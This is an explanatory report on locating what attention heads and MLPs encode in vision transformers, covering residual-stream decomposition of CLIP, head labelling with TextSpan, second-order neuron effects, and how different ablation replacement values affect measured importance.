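# Locating what attention and MLP components encode in vision transformers

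## What are the parts of a vision transformer, and what does it mean for one to encode something?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. It keeps one vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each patch and updates these vectors through a stack of blocks with the same design. Each block contains an attention layer, which passes information between the vectors, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer that transforms each vector separately. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, took this architecture almost unchanged from text transformers. After training on 14 million to 300 million images, their models came close to or beat the best convolutional networks, then the dominant type for image recognition.

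Much research since then has tried to find which component of a ViT, at what depth and on which patch's vector, carries a given piece of information, such as that the image shows a dog or that it shows three dogs. Researchers usually state such findings as "component C encodes property P", which can mean at least three things. Evidence for one meaning is often no evidence for the others. Telling the meanings apart requires some familiarity with the parts of the model.

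### One image through a ViT-B/16

In the name ViT-B/16, B stands for the "Base" size and 16 for the side of a patch in pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. With three colour values per pixel, a patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a learned matrix E maps them to a vector of width 768. (The two figures agree by accident. The "Large" model maps the same 768 numbers to 1,024.) These vectors are the patch tokens. The model puts one more learned vector in front of them, the class token or CLS, which belongs to no patch. It then adds a position embedding to every token, a learned vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. The starting state is therefore a table of 197 rows and 768 columns:

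$$z_0 = [x_{class};\ x^1E;\ x^2E;\ \dots;\ x^{196}E] + E_{pos}$$

Twelve blocks then update this table. Block ℓ does so in two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention, the attention layer. LN is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each token's vector so that its entries have a standard mean and spread. Because of the term after the plus sign, each component adds to a token instead of replacing it. After the last block, a token is the sum of its starting vector and 24 additions, twelve from attention layers and twelve from MLPs. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and say that components read from it and write to it. At the end, the model normalises the class token once more, and a linear classifier turns the result into one score per class.

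The attention layer of a ViT-B/16 consists of 12 heads that work in parallel. From the normalised tokens z, each head computes three vectors of width 64 for every token, called query, key and value, and combines them as follows:

$$[q, k, v] = zU_{qkv}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = Av$$

A is a table of 197 by 197 weights. Its entry in row i and column j depends on how well the query of token i matches the key of token j, and the softmax function makes the weights in each row positive and gives them a sum of 1. The head's result for token i is thus a weighted average of the values of all tokens, its own included. The layer sets the 12 results side by side and multiplies them by an output matrix $U_{msa}$, which brings them back to width 768. If one cuts that matrix into 12 strips of 64 rows, one per head, the same operation becomes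 a sum:

$$\mathrm{MSA}(z) = \sum_{h=1}^{12} A_h v_h U^{h}_{msa}$$

Each head adds its own term to the residual stream, so one can study any of the model's 144 heads as a separate component.

The MLP takes one token x at a time. With the constant terms left out, its formula is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

$W_1$ expands the token fourfold, from 768 to 3,072 numbers. The function σ (GELU) leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, and $W_2$ maps the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 hidden units is a neuron. One row of $W_1$ determines which inputs activate it, and one column of $W_2$ is the vector it adds when active. The MLP in each block has about 4.7 million weights, twice as many as the attention layer.

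Later models keep the two additions per block but vary other details. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) describes the changes in three families. DINOv2 inserts a learned scaling called LayerScale, DINOv3 supplies position through a rotation scheme, and AIMv2 has no class token. Some of these models also use a gated MLP, $W_2(\sigma(W_1x) \odot W_3x)$, which multiplies each hidden unit by the matching output of a second linear map.

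Vision transformers (ViTs) differ more in training than in architecture. Supervised ViTs learn to predict human-assigned image labels. Models in the DINO family learn without labels by training a student network to match a teacher network's output on different crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. CLIP models learn from captioned images, and training moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches. The training method affects what researchers can measure later. A supervised model provides class scores, and CLIP provides a similarity between image and text. For a DINO or MAE encoder, a researcher usually has to attach a classifier or choose another output before it makes sense to ask what the model uses a component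 for.

### What the architecture fixes

In the equations above, rows of the table interact only when A is computed and when it is multiplied by v. Both steps are part of attention, so only attention moves information between tokens. Normalisation and the MLP process each token separately, with the same weights for all. A property that depends on several patches, such as the number of objects in a picture, therefore cannot appear on any one token until attention has moved information from the other patches to it.

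*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses without this exchange between patches. Murphy trained a small ViT (12 blocks, width 192, three heads per block) on 100 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The unmodified model classified 78.2% of validation images correctly. A version without attention layers, which simply averaged its patch tokens at the end, still reached 69.2%, although the predictions from a single image's patches often covered more than 50 different classes. Murphy also trained versions in between, with a penalty on the information that heads write to the residual stream. About one nat (1.4 bits) for every ten patches was enough to raise accuracy by 1 to 2%. Local evidence is evidently very useful for telling 100 kinds of object apart, but it may not be as useful for a task like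 counting. These models also learned to do without attention, so the results don't show how much accuracy a normally trained ViT would lose if its attention were removed.

Attention can compute as well as move information between tokens. The weights in A depend on the content of the tokens, so a head can compare tokens and select among them. Averaging over 197 tokens can also be a computation. For example, the average can give the share of patches that contain something dark, which is a crude count. The architecture excludes only an MLP that fetches information from another token. An MLP in a late block can still use information from the whole image when it processes the class token alone, because earlier heads have collected that information there.

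### Where one can read a block

Odonnat and colleagues distinguish eight places in every block where a researcher can record activations, the numbers the model produces while processing an image.

| Site | What it holds | Width in ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| First normalisation (LN1) | The rescaled residual stream, as input to attention | 768 |
| Attention output (MHA) | The addition that the attention layer makes | 768 |
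| First residual sum (RC1) | The residual stream after that addition | 768 |
| Second normalisation (LN2) | The rescaled residual stream, as input to the MLP | 768 |
| First MLP layer (FC1) | $W_1x$, before the non-linear function | 3,072 |
| MLP activation (Act) | $\sigma(W_1x)$, the values of the neurons | 3,072 |
| Second MLP layer (FC2) | The addition that the MLP makes | 768 |
| Second residual sum (RC2) | The residual stream as the block passes it on | 768 |

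With 12 blocks and 197 tokens, this comes to 18,912 vectors for one image, not counting the queries, keys and values of single heads. Researchers can describe each vector in terms of its neurons or other units, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set, and researchers can fit one at any of these sites.

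Many studies read only RC2, which is a poor choice for questions about components. The two residual sums hold everything that any component has written so far, whereas the attention output and the second MLP layer each hold the work of one component. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the length of the vector that arrives at a component with the length of what the component adds, using a ViT-B/16. For the class token, the arriving vector dominated in the first half of the network and the additions weighed more in the second half; for patch tokens, the pattern was reversed. Length is a rough measure, because a short addition can carry the fact that decides the answer. But Raghu and colleagues also trained models without the "plus $z$" terms in one block, and the activations before that block bore little resemblance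 to those after it. Information found in the residual sum of block 9 may well have been there since block 3.

### Three meanings of "encode"

Suppose someone reports that the MLP of block 7 encodes the number of objects in the image. Neuroscientists encounter similar claims about brain areas, and Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort out what people in several fields mean by them. On the loosest reading, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on. This tells us almost nothing about a ViT, because every activation is a function of the image, and the raw pixels would represent the object count as well as anything else does. The paper gives the example of the retina, whose output carries the identity of the objects in view but needs much further processing before a simple readout could extract it.

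A more useful claim is that the count is decodable, meaning that a trained readout of limited power, usually a linear one, can recover it from the MLP's output. To test this, researchers record that output for many images with known counts, fit a linear classifier to some of them and test it on the rest. If the classifier succeeds, the output contains the count in a form that is easy to read out. As Baker and colleagues stress, this does not show that any later part of the model uses it.

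A second claim is that the MLP computed the count and did not merely pass it on, which requires checking the MLP's input as well as its output. An MLP's output at a token is a function of that token's vector, so it cannot contain anything about the image that the vector lacked. "Computed" can then only mean that the MLP turned the count from a form the readout cannot use into one it can. To test this, one can fit the same readout before the MLP, at LN2, and after it, at FC2, and look for a gain. If the readout already succeeds at LN2, the MLP may just be copying. Attention is harder to test because a head can also fetch a finished count from another token, so one has to check the tokens it draws on as well. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) developed a suitable tool for language models, which measures how much a representation improves the prediction of a property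 over a baseline. With plain word vectors as the baseline, properties such as part of speech remained accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. A component's input could serve as the baseline in the same way.

The third claim is that the model uses the count this MLP writes. Testing this requires intervening on the model, because reading its activations can't show whether it uses them. A researcher might take the MLP's output from an image with three objects, insert it while the model processes an image with two, and see whether the answer changes to three. Any other wrong answer would show only that the MLP does something important, which may have nothing to do with counting.

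In practice, one of these claims can be true when another is false. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black squares and rectangles, one to ten per image, until it made no errors on training or test images. By the middle layers, a linear readout recovered the count from the class token with more than 90% accuracy. But replacing the class token at those layers with one from an image with a different count did not change the prediction. The prediction followed the swap only in the final layers. For object tokens in the middle layers, the linear readout was weak, but swapping the tokens changed the prediction. This is possible because later components are not linear readouts and can use information that a linear readout recovers poorly. The experiment leaves the second claim open, because Huang and Chang read and replaced whole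 tokens rather than the outputs of separate attention layers or MLPs, so their results don't show which component did the counting.

P is also hard to separate from other features. In images like these, the number of dark patches tends to rise with the number of objects, so a readout could do well above chance by tracking darkness. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) calls a response "sensitive" to a feature if it carries information about it, and "specific" only if it varies with little else. Above-chance readout on these images doesn't establish specificity. Supporting any of the three claims about count would require images that vary count and dark area independently.

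Five methods supply most of the evidence on ViTs. Linear probes, the trained readouts just described, test whether a property can be decoded. Class-space projection is also a readout, but it needs no training because it applies the model's own final classifier to an intermediate token. The other three methods concern whether the model uses the property. The first splits the final output into each component's direct contribution, ignoring effects that pass through later components. Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, such as its average over many images. Activation patching replaces it with the output from another image, as in the swap above. None of the five methods alone establishes that a component computed the property.

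## Which components write the final representation?

Since the final class token is a sum of additions, one can ask what each component contributed to it. To obtain the sum, substitute the first update equation of the last block into the second, do the same for the block before it, and continue down to the input. If $\mathrm{MSA}_\ell$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ stand for what the two components of block ℓ add, a model with L blocks ends with

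$$[z_L]_{cls} = [z_0]_{cls} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}[\mathrm{MSA}_\ell]_{cls} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}[\mathrm{MLP}_\ell]_{cls}$$

The initial class token is the same for every image, so all image-specific information in the output comes from the other terms, of which a ViT-B has 24.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this identity to study CLIP. CLIP's image encoder ends with a learned matrix P, which maps the class token into a space that images share with text. Because P is linear, it can be applied to each component's term separately, producing a vector that a researcher can compare with the vector of a sentence such as "a photo of a dog". This vector is the component's direct effect, the part of its influence that reaches the output through the residual stream without passing through any later component.

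### Splitting attention by head and patch

Each attention term splits further. A head's value matrix and its strip of the output matrix multiply into a single matrix, $W_{VO}$. The share of head h in block ℓ that comes from token i is then

$$c_{i,\ell,h} = \alpha_i^{\ell,h}\ \mathrm{LN}(z^i_{\ell-1})\ W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\ P$$

where $\alpha_i^{\ell,h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to token i. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which interprets CLIP's heads from their weights alone, compares the attention weights to a router: they determine that information flows from an apple's patch to the class token, for instance, while $W_{VO}$ determines that the information is "redness".

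A CLIP ViT-L/14 has 24 blocks with 16 heads each and 257 tokens, so the formula yields 98,688 vectors per image. Summing over tokens gives one vector per head. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses these vectors to audit all 384 heads. Summing over heads and blocks gives one vector per token position, and Gandelsman and colleagues turned these into heatmaps of the regions that push the output towards a given text. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, their heatmaps separated object from background with 75.2% pixel accuracy, against 70.3% for the best of six older methods. However, $z^i_{\ell-1}$ is the token as it stands at the head's input, and by block 22 it may hold information that earlier heads brought in from elsewhere in the image. The good segmentation suggests that late patch tokens keep a lot of local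 content, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

### The last normalisation

The equations so far leave out one step, because CLIP normalises the class token before it applies P:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's entries, γ and β are learned vectors, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since σ depends on the whole token, the normalised sum does not equal the sum of normalised terms. To get around this, Gandelsman and colleagues run the model once, record μ and σ for the image, and treat them as constants. The multiplication by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ then becomes part of P, and they divide the remaining offset equally among the terms. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) derives the sum in the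 same way.

With these constants, the terms still add up exactly to the model's output for that image. However, removing a component would change σ and slightly rescale all the other terms. The sum does not include this effect because σ is held fixed. The normalisations inside the blocks do not cause this problem, because the sum uses only the components' outputs, which already reflect any normalisation of their inputs.

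### What CLIP's components write directly

To measure direct effects, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced terms of the sum with their averages over the ImageNet validation images. They left the forward pass itself alone, so later components still received the original outputs. Then they measured zero-shot accuracy: the model's prediction is the class whose name, placed in a sentence like "An image of a dog", has the text vector most similar to the image vector. The models were three openly available CLIP encoders. Replacing the direct effects of all MLPs at once had little effect:

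| Model | Unmodified accuracy (%) | All MLP terms averaged (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 3.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 1.65 |

They then averaged the attention terms cumulatively, from the first block upwards. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four attention layers, where it dropped steeply. Averaging what heads read from the class token itself, rather than from patches, lowered the ViT-L's accuracy by less than one point. So late attention heads move nearly all the information CLIP's output needs for classification from the patch tokens to the class token. This fits the earlier observation by Raghu and colleagues that additions to the class token are larger than the incoming vector only in the second half of a ViT.

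### Labelling heads with TextSpan

A head's contribution lies in the same space as text, so one can look for sentences that describe how it varies from image to image. Gandelsman and colleagues do this one head at a time with an algorithm they call TextSpan.

1. Run K images through the model and store the head's contribution to each as a row of a matrix C.
2. Encode a pool of M candidate descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, and project each onto the span of the head's outputs. These are the rows of a matrix R.
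3. Take the dot product of every description with every one of the K outputs, and pick the description whose dot products vary most across images.
4. Subtract from every row of C and R its component along the chosen direction, so that the next pick has to explain something new.
5. Repeat the last two steps until there are m descriptions.

The procedure resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in a set of vectors, except that TextSpan may only choose directions from a list of sentences. The list came from ChatGPT and held 3,498 general image descriptions. The researchers applied TextSpan to the 64 heads in the last four layers of the ViT-L. (Layer numbers start at 0, so L23 is the last.)

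| Head | Some of its top descriptions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| L23.H10 | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "The number fifteen" | Counting |
| L22.H8 | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" | Letters |
| L22.H1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" | Shapes |
| L21.H11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | Geolocation |
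| L20.H10 | "A bowl", "Nostalgic pathways", "A laptop" | None evident |

To check the descriptions, they projected each head's contribution onto its 60 chosen text directions and averaged all other terms. The model still reached 72.77%, against 75.25% unmodified. This gives the descriptions only limited support, because each head in this model passes everything through a value vector of width 64. Its output can therefore vary in only about 64 dimensions, and 60 directions fill most of that space regardless of their meaning. The better evidence is that the ChatGPT sentences beat both common English words and random vectors at every m they tried, including m = 10.

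The labels need some care. The researchers assigned them by reading the lists. They had also added more examples of patterns they had already noticed, such as colours and letters, to the pool by hand, which makes those patterns easier to find again. L23.H10 responds to descriptions of written numbers as well as group sizes, so "number" might be a better name than "counting". The texture descriptions appear under L23.H12 in the main text but under L22.H0 in the appendix, so anyone who wants to use that head should rerun the algorithm. Many heads, like L20.H10, have no obvious theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right sentence, or that the role may only show when several heads are considered together.

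*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) offers some outside support for the letter heads. It analyzed the geometry of head outputs and also found letter-reading heads in late layers.

A stricter test of a head's label is whether it predicts the effect of removing the head. Gandelsman and colleagues ran this test on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to rely on the background, so they misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The researchers took every head they had labelled as geolocation or image location and replaced its direct contribution with an average. They then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

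| Model | Unmodified (%) | Location heads removed (%) | Best of five random sets (%) | Margin over random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 5.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 | 15.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 6.3 |

The result people usually cite is the ViT-L's gain from about 48% to 73%. Removing the best of five random sets gave 10 of those 25 points. The other 15 are decent evidence for the location labels, since that control is demanding. In the ViT-B, the margin over random removal is only about five points. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) gives another reason to use such controls. It reports ablating each of the 144 heads of a ViT-B CLIP in turn and finding that removing a single harmful head improved image–text retrieval by up to 1.2% in mean recall. An improvement after removing a head therefore doesn't, by itself, confirm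 a theory of what that head did.

### Why a small direct effect does not make MLPs unimportant

The sum includes only what each component writes on the class token. An MLP processes all tokens, and 256 of the 257 in a ViT-L/14 are patch tokens. If an MLP writes something useful on a patch token and a head later moves it to the class token, all of it is counted as the head's contribution. The MLP figures therefore don't establish that attention is mainly responsible for CLIP's final representation, although *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* draws roughly that conclusion from its own version of the decomposition and calls attention the "principal driver of semantic alignment".

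A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose a model has to report whether one particular patch contains a red spot. The MLP of block 5 detects the spot and writes f·u on that patch token, where u is some fixed direction and f is 1 if the spot is there and 0 if not. It writes nothing on the class token. In block 9, a head attends from the class token to that patch with weight 1, and its matrix $W_{VO}$ turns u into another direction v. The classifier's score is the length of the class token along v, so the score equals f. Half of the images contain the spot. Leaving normalisation aside, the possible interventions give these scores:

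| Intervention | Score with spot | Score without spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Average the MLP's term in the sum | 1 | 0 |
| Set the MLP's output to zero on all tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Average the head's term in the sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The MLP's direct effect is zero because its term in the sum is zero for every image. Its total effect, which includes what later components do with its output, is complete because the model cannot answer at all without the MLP. The difference between the two is the indirect effect, which here equals the total effect. The head has a complete direct effect, although it only moves a finished answer from one token to another.

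An MLP in an early block can also affect the output through what it writes on the class token, which may change the query vectors of later heads and therefore which patches they attend to. This effect is included in the heads' terms of the sum, not the MLP's. An MLP's direct effect equals its total effect only in the last block. No attention layer follows that MLP, so nothing it writes on patch tokens can reach the output of a model that reads only the class token.

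The CLIP results, then, establish that late attention heads do the final writing. They leave open where the content came from.

### One step further back: second-order effects

The decomposition can go a step further. The token $z^i$ that a head draws on is itself a sum of earlier additions, so one can single out the part that a given MLP neuron wrote and follow it through the head. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, define the second-order effect of neuron n in layer ℓ on image I as

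$$\phi_n^\ell(I) = \sum_{\ell'=\ell+1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{K}\big(p_i^{\ell,n}(I)\,a_i^{\ell',h}(I)\big)\,\big(w^{\ell,n}\,W_{VO}^{\ell',h}\,P\big)$$

The first bracket is the neuron's activation p on token i times the attention weight a that a later head gives to that token, a number that depends on the image. The second bracket is the direction w that the neuron writes, sent through the head's matrix and into the image–text space. This vector is the same for every image. In the toy case, p is f, a is 1 and the vector is v, so the second-order effect is the whole answer.

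Gandelsman and colleagues measured these effects mainly in OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a CLIP model with 12 layers. They replaced the second-order effects of all neurons in one layer with averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images and measured the drop in zero-shot accuracy. Accuracy dropped most for layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects (9 to 11). In a ViT-L, the drops were smaller and spread over more layers. These results are consistent with late MLPs preparing content on the tokens and the last attention heads collecting it.

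The researchers estimated that each neuron matters on less than 2% of images. On most images, they could replace a neuron's second-order effect with its average without much harm, as long as they kept the original effect on the few images where it was largest.

They also found that accuracy hardly changed when they replaced each neuron's effect with its first principal component, a single direction scaled to fit each image. The formula allows more than one direction per neuron, because several heads can read a neuron's output and each maps it to its own direction. In layer 9, the first component accounts for 48.2% of the variance, so the rest seems to matter little for ImageNet classes, though it might matter for another task.

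Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, separated the paths through neurons and attention heads in a convolutional version of CLIP whose only attention layer is at its end. Representing each neuron's contribution with one direction lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%. Using one direction for each neuron-head pair kept it at 70.7%, as it must, because a pair's contribution is always a number times a fixed vector. A more informative result is that keeping only a fixed 20% of the pairs lowered accuracy by about 5%. One neuron that responds to butterflies in general had a path through one head that responded mostly to butterfly patterns on clothing.

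Gandelsman and colleagues also compared second-order effects with total effects, which they measured by replacing the neurons' activations and letting the rest of the model run. They call total effects "indirect effects", a term this report uses more narrowly. Accuracy after replacing all of layer 9 was 52.3% with the total-effect intervention and 29.6% with the second-order one. They attribute the gap to self-repair, the tendency of later components to make up for a missing one, which seems plausible. The second-order intervention leaves no room for self-repair because it subtracts the neurons' contributions from the output after the model has run. The 52.3% figure is therefore the relevant one for how much the model depends on layer 9.

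The researchers labeled neurons by approximating each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of a few text vectors. Most neurons' labels covered several unrelated concepts. One neuron in layer 9 has both "yacht" and "cabriolet" among its top words, and the images on which it has the greatest effect show boats as well as cars.

They tested these labels by trying to fool the model with them. For each pair of classes, they collected words from neurons that push towards the wrong class, had a language model describe scenes using those words, and had an image generator draw the scenes. For dog and deer, an average of 22.7 out of 100 images fooled the classifier, compared with 0.3 using words from random neurons and 6.3 using labels derived from total effects. For the other four pairs, the rate was between 5 and 8 in 100. The labels thus predict some mistakes that one would not guess from the class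 names, although most attempts failed.

Second-order effects still cover only some of the routes by which a neuron can affect the final representation. They treat the attention weights as fixed, so they omit any effect a neuron has by changing where a head attends. They also omit effects that pass through a later MLP.

### Other models than CLIP

Most vision transformers have no text encoder, and some have a more complicated structure than a stack of identical blocks. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, dealt with both problems. Their first tool starts at the model's output and goes backwards through the recorded operations. It splits the result at every linear step and stops at the first non-linear one, which yields the direct contributions $c_i$ without a new derivation for each architecture. Their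 second tool learns one linear map $f_i$ per component, which carries that component's contribution into CLIP's space. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\ z_{CLIP}\Big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I\rVert_F$$

The first part makes the mapped contributions sum to a vector close to CLIP's for the same image. The second keeps each map close to a rotation. Rotations preserve lengths, so a component that varies mostly with shape and only slightly with texture should still do so after the mapping.

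Balasubramanian and colleagues then averaged out the direct contributions of layers one after another, starting from the last. In CLIP and DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy dropped quickly to zero. In the models trained on ImageNet itself (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), it declined gradually and reached zero only after they had averaged out more than half of the layers. MaxViT's accuracy barely fell when they did this to its last four layers. The concentration in a few late layers is therefore a property of CLIP and DINOv2, not of vision transformers in general. The difference may come from the training data, since the gradual decline occurred in both supervised and self-supervised models.

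Single components also had clear roles less often than the CLIP head labels might suggest. Many components carried the same feature, and single components of Swin and MaxViT did not respond strongly to any feature. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore scored each pair of component and feature instead of naming heads. For example, the score for "location" is the correlation between the component's contribution and the whole representation, after projecting both onto the directions of words like "beach", "forest" and "city". When they averaged out the ten components most specific to location, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose in all six models, from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT and from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO, for instance. These figures compare the edited model only with the unmodified one, so we can't tell from them how much averaging out ten random components would have changed accuracy.

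The text labels are the weak part of the method. DeiT has its own classifier, so one can run TextSpan on it with either the classifier's class vectors or CLIP's text vectors after the mapping. On average, the two runs shared only 18.5% of a component's top ten classes. With a single map for all components, the overlap was 8%. This low agreement is a reason for caution about claims that a head in DeiT or DINO "encodes" a concept when they rely on a mapping into CLIP's space.

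### Do head labels predict behaviour?

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) tested head labels much more thoroughly, but in text-generating models rather than an image encoder. They studied Mistral-7B and vision-language models such as LLaVA-NeXT, in which a language model receives a vision encoder's output as additional tokens. All the heads they changed are in the language model, so the results don't show what components of a vision transformer encode, although the same test design could be used there.

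Their method is related to TextSpan, but instead of sentences it uses the vectors with which the language model scores each possible next token. To rank heads for a concept such as colour, they keep only the vectors of colour words. An algorithm called simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit then repeatedly picks the word vector that best matches the unexplained part of the head's outputs over all samples, and refits the weights of all the vectors picked so far. The heads for which colour words explain the largest share of the variance count as colour heads.

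Basile and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the top heads by −1 to suppress the concept, or by 5 to strengthen it. Later layers received the changed output, so this tests total effects. As controls, they used ten random sets of heads with the same distribution over layers, as well as heads chosen with class-space projection. In captions by LLaVA-NeXT-7B, reversing 16 colour heads cut the number of colour words to 18% of the original, while reversing the random sets raised it to about 115%. Caption quality, measured by agreement with human captions, stayed at 91%. Reversing 16 quantity heads cut the number of number words to 10% and changed "Two men holding a large check" to "Man holding a check". Strengthening eight colour heads raised the number of colour words by half.

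The labels were also accurate across datasets. Reversing the heads that the method had selected for handwritten digits also impaired recognition of house numbers and even traffic signs, many of which contain numerals. The method worked less well for textures. Reversing 16 heads selected for textures lowered texture recognition only to 94% of its original level, compared with 99% for random heads.

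Unlike the Waterbirds experiment, this test moves the behaviour in both directions, measures damage to everything else, and compares the chosen heads with random ones from the same layers. One flaw is that reversing a head's sign removes information and also sends a misleading signal to later layers. For the counting head in CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues give a list of descriptions and some retrieved images with the same number of objects. A comparable test would rescale that head alone and check whether the image's representation moves from "two dogs" towards "three dogs" while its similarity to "dog" stays the same.

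## What does removing a head or an MLP show?

Ablation in the usual sense changes a component's output while the model is running, so it measures a total effect, which averaging terms in the final sum does not. The researcher has to replace the missing output with something, and the choice of replacement can affect the result more than the component does.

### Four replacement values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation "total" if the replacement carries no information about the input. Four methods meet this condition. Zero ablation replaces the output with the zero vector. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs. Resample ablation uses its output on another input, drawn at random. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant vector that disturbs the model's predictions least:

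$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\, D_{KL}\big(M(X)\,\|\,M_A(X,a)\big)$$

M(X) is the model's normal prediction for input X, and $M_A(X,a)$ is its prediction when component A's output is fixed at a. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and is zero if the two are the same.

A small example shows how much the replacement matters. Suppose a head always writes a vector along one direction, with length 6 if the image has some property and 4 if it does not. The output is thus 5 plus or minus 1, and only the sign of the deviation carries the property. Suppose also that the model turns the length s into a probability that the property is present, $p = 1/(1+e^{-3(s-5)})$, which gives 0.95 for s = 6 and 0.05 for s = 4. If half of the images have the property, the four methods compare as follows:

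| Ablation | Replacement | Shift in the later layers' input | Probability of "present" | Average divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 or 6 | 0.0000003 | 7.3 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 | 0 or 2 | 0.05 or 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Optimal | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

All four methods delete the same information, because none of the replacements depends on the input image. After mean ablation, the model rates the property as about equally likely to be present or absent, as it should when its only evidence is gone. After zero ablation, it gives the property a probability close to zero on every image, because zero is far below any value the head normally outputs. Zero ablation therefore mixes the effect of losing information with the effect of an unfamiliar input. Resample ablation keeps the input familiar, but that input indicates the wrong answer half of the time.

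Li and Janson call the first kind of damage deletion and the second spoofing. Since the optimal constant also deletes everything, any extra damage from another total method must come from spoofing. They measured the proportions in GPT-2-small, a language model with 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So even with mean ablation, about two thirds of a typical component's measured importance came from spoofing. The proportions may differ in a vision transformer, but the same calculation applies to any kind of input.

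In the example, mean ablation and optimal ablation use the same constant because the two output values lie symmetrically around 5. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the rest of the model responds linearly to the component and error is measured as squared distance. Otherwise it can be a poor choice. For example, a head that writes long vectors in many directions may have an average output near zero, even though it never produces such an output. Finding the optimal constant, however, requires a separate optimisation for each component.

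Both methods also need a set of images that vary in the property under study. If every image in the set shows three objects, the average output may still encode that count, in which case ablating the component will not remove it.

### Removing a route or a whole layer

Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen tokens instead of removing a whole component. The researcher adds −∞ to selected attention scores before the softmax, which sets the corresponding weights to zero. This can, for example, stop the class token from attending to the patches that show a dog. Because the weights in each row must still sum to 1, the remaining ones grow. If the blocked patches had received half of the class token's attention in a head, the other weights in that row double. The head's output for the class token therefore loses the blocked patches' contribution and also includes more from the remaining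 tokens.

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) object to knockout because, like zero ablation, it uses an arbitrary value, zero, that the later layers may never have received. They instead replace the image tokens' keys and values with average representations.

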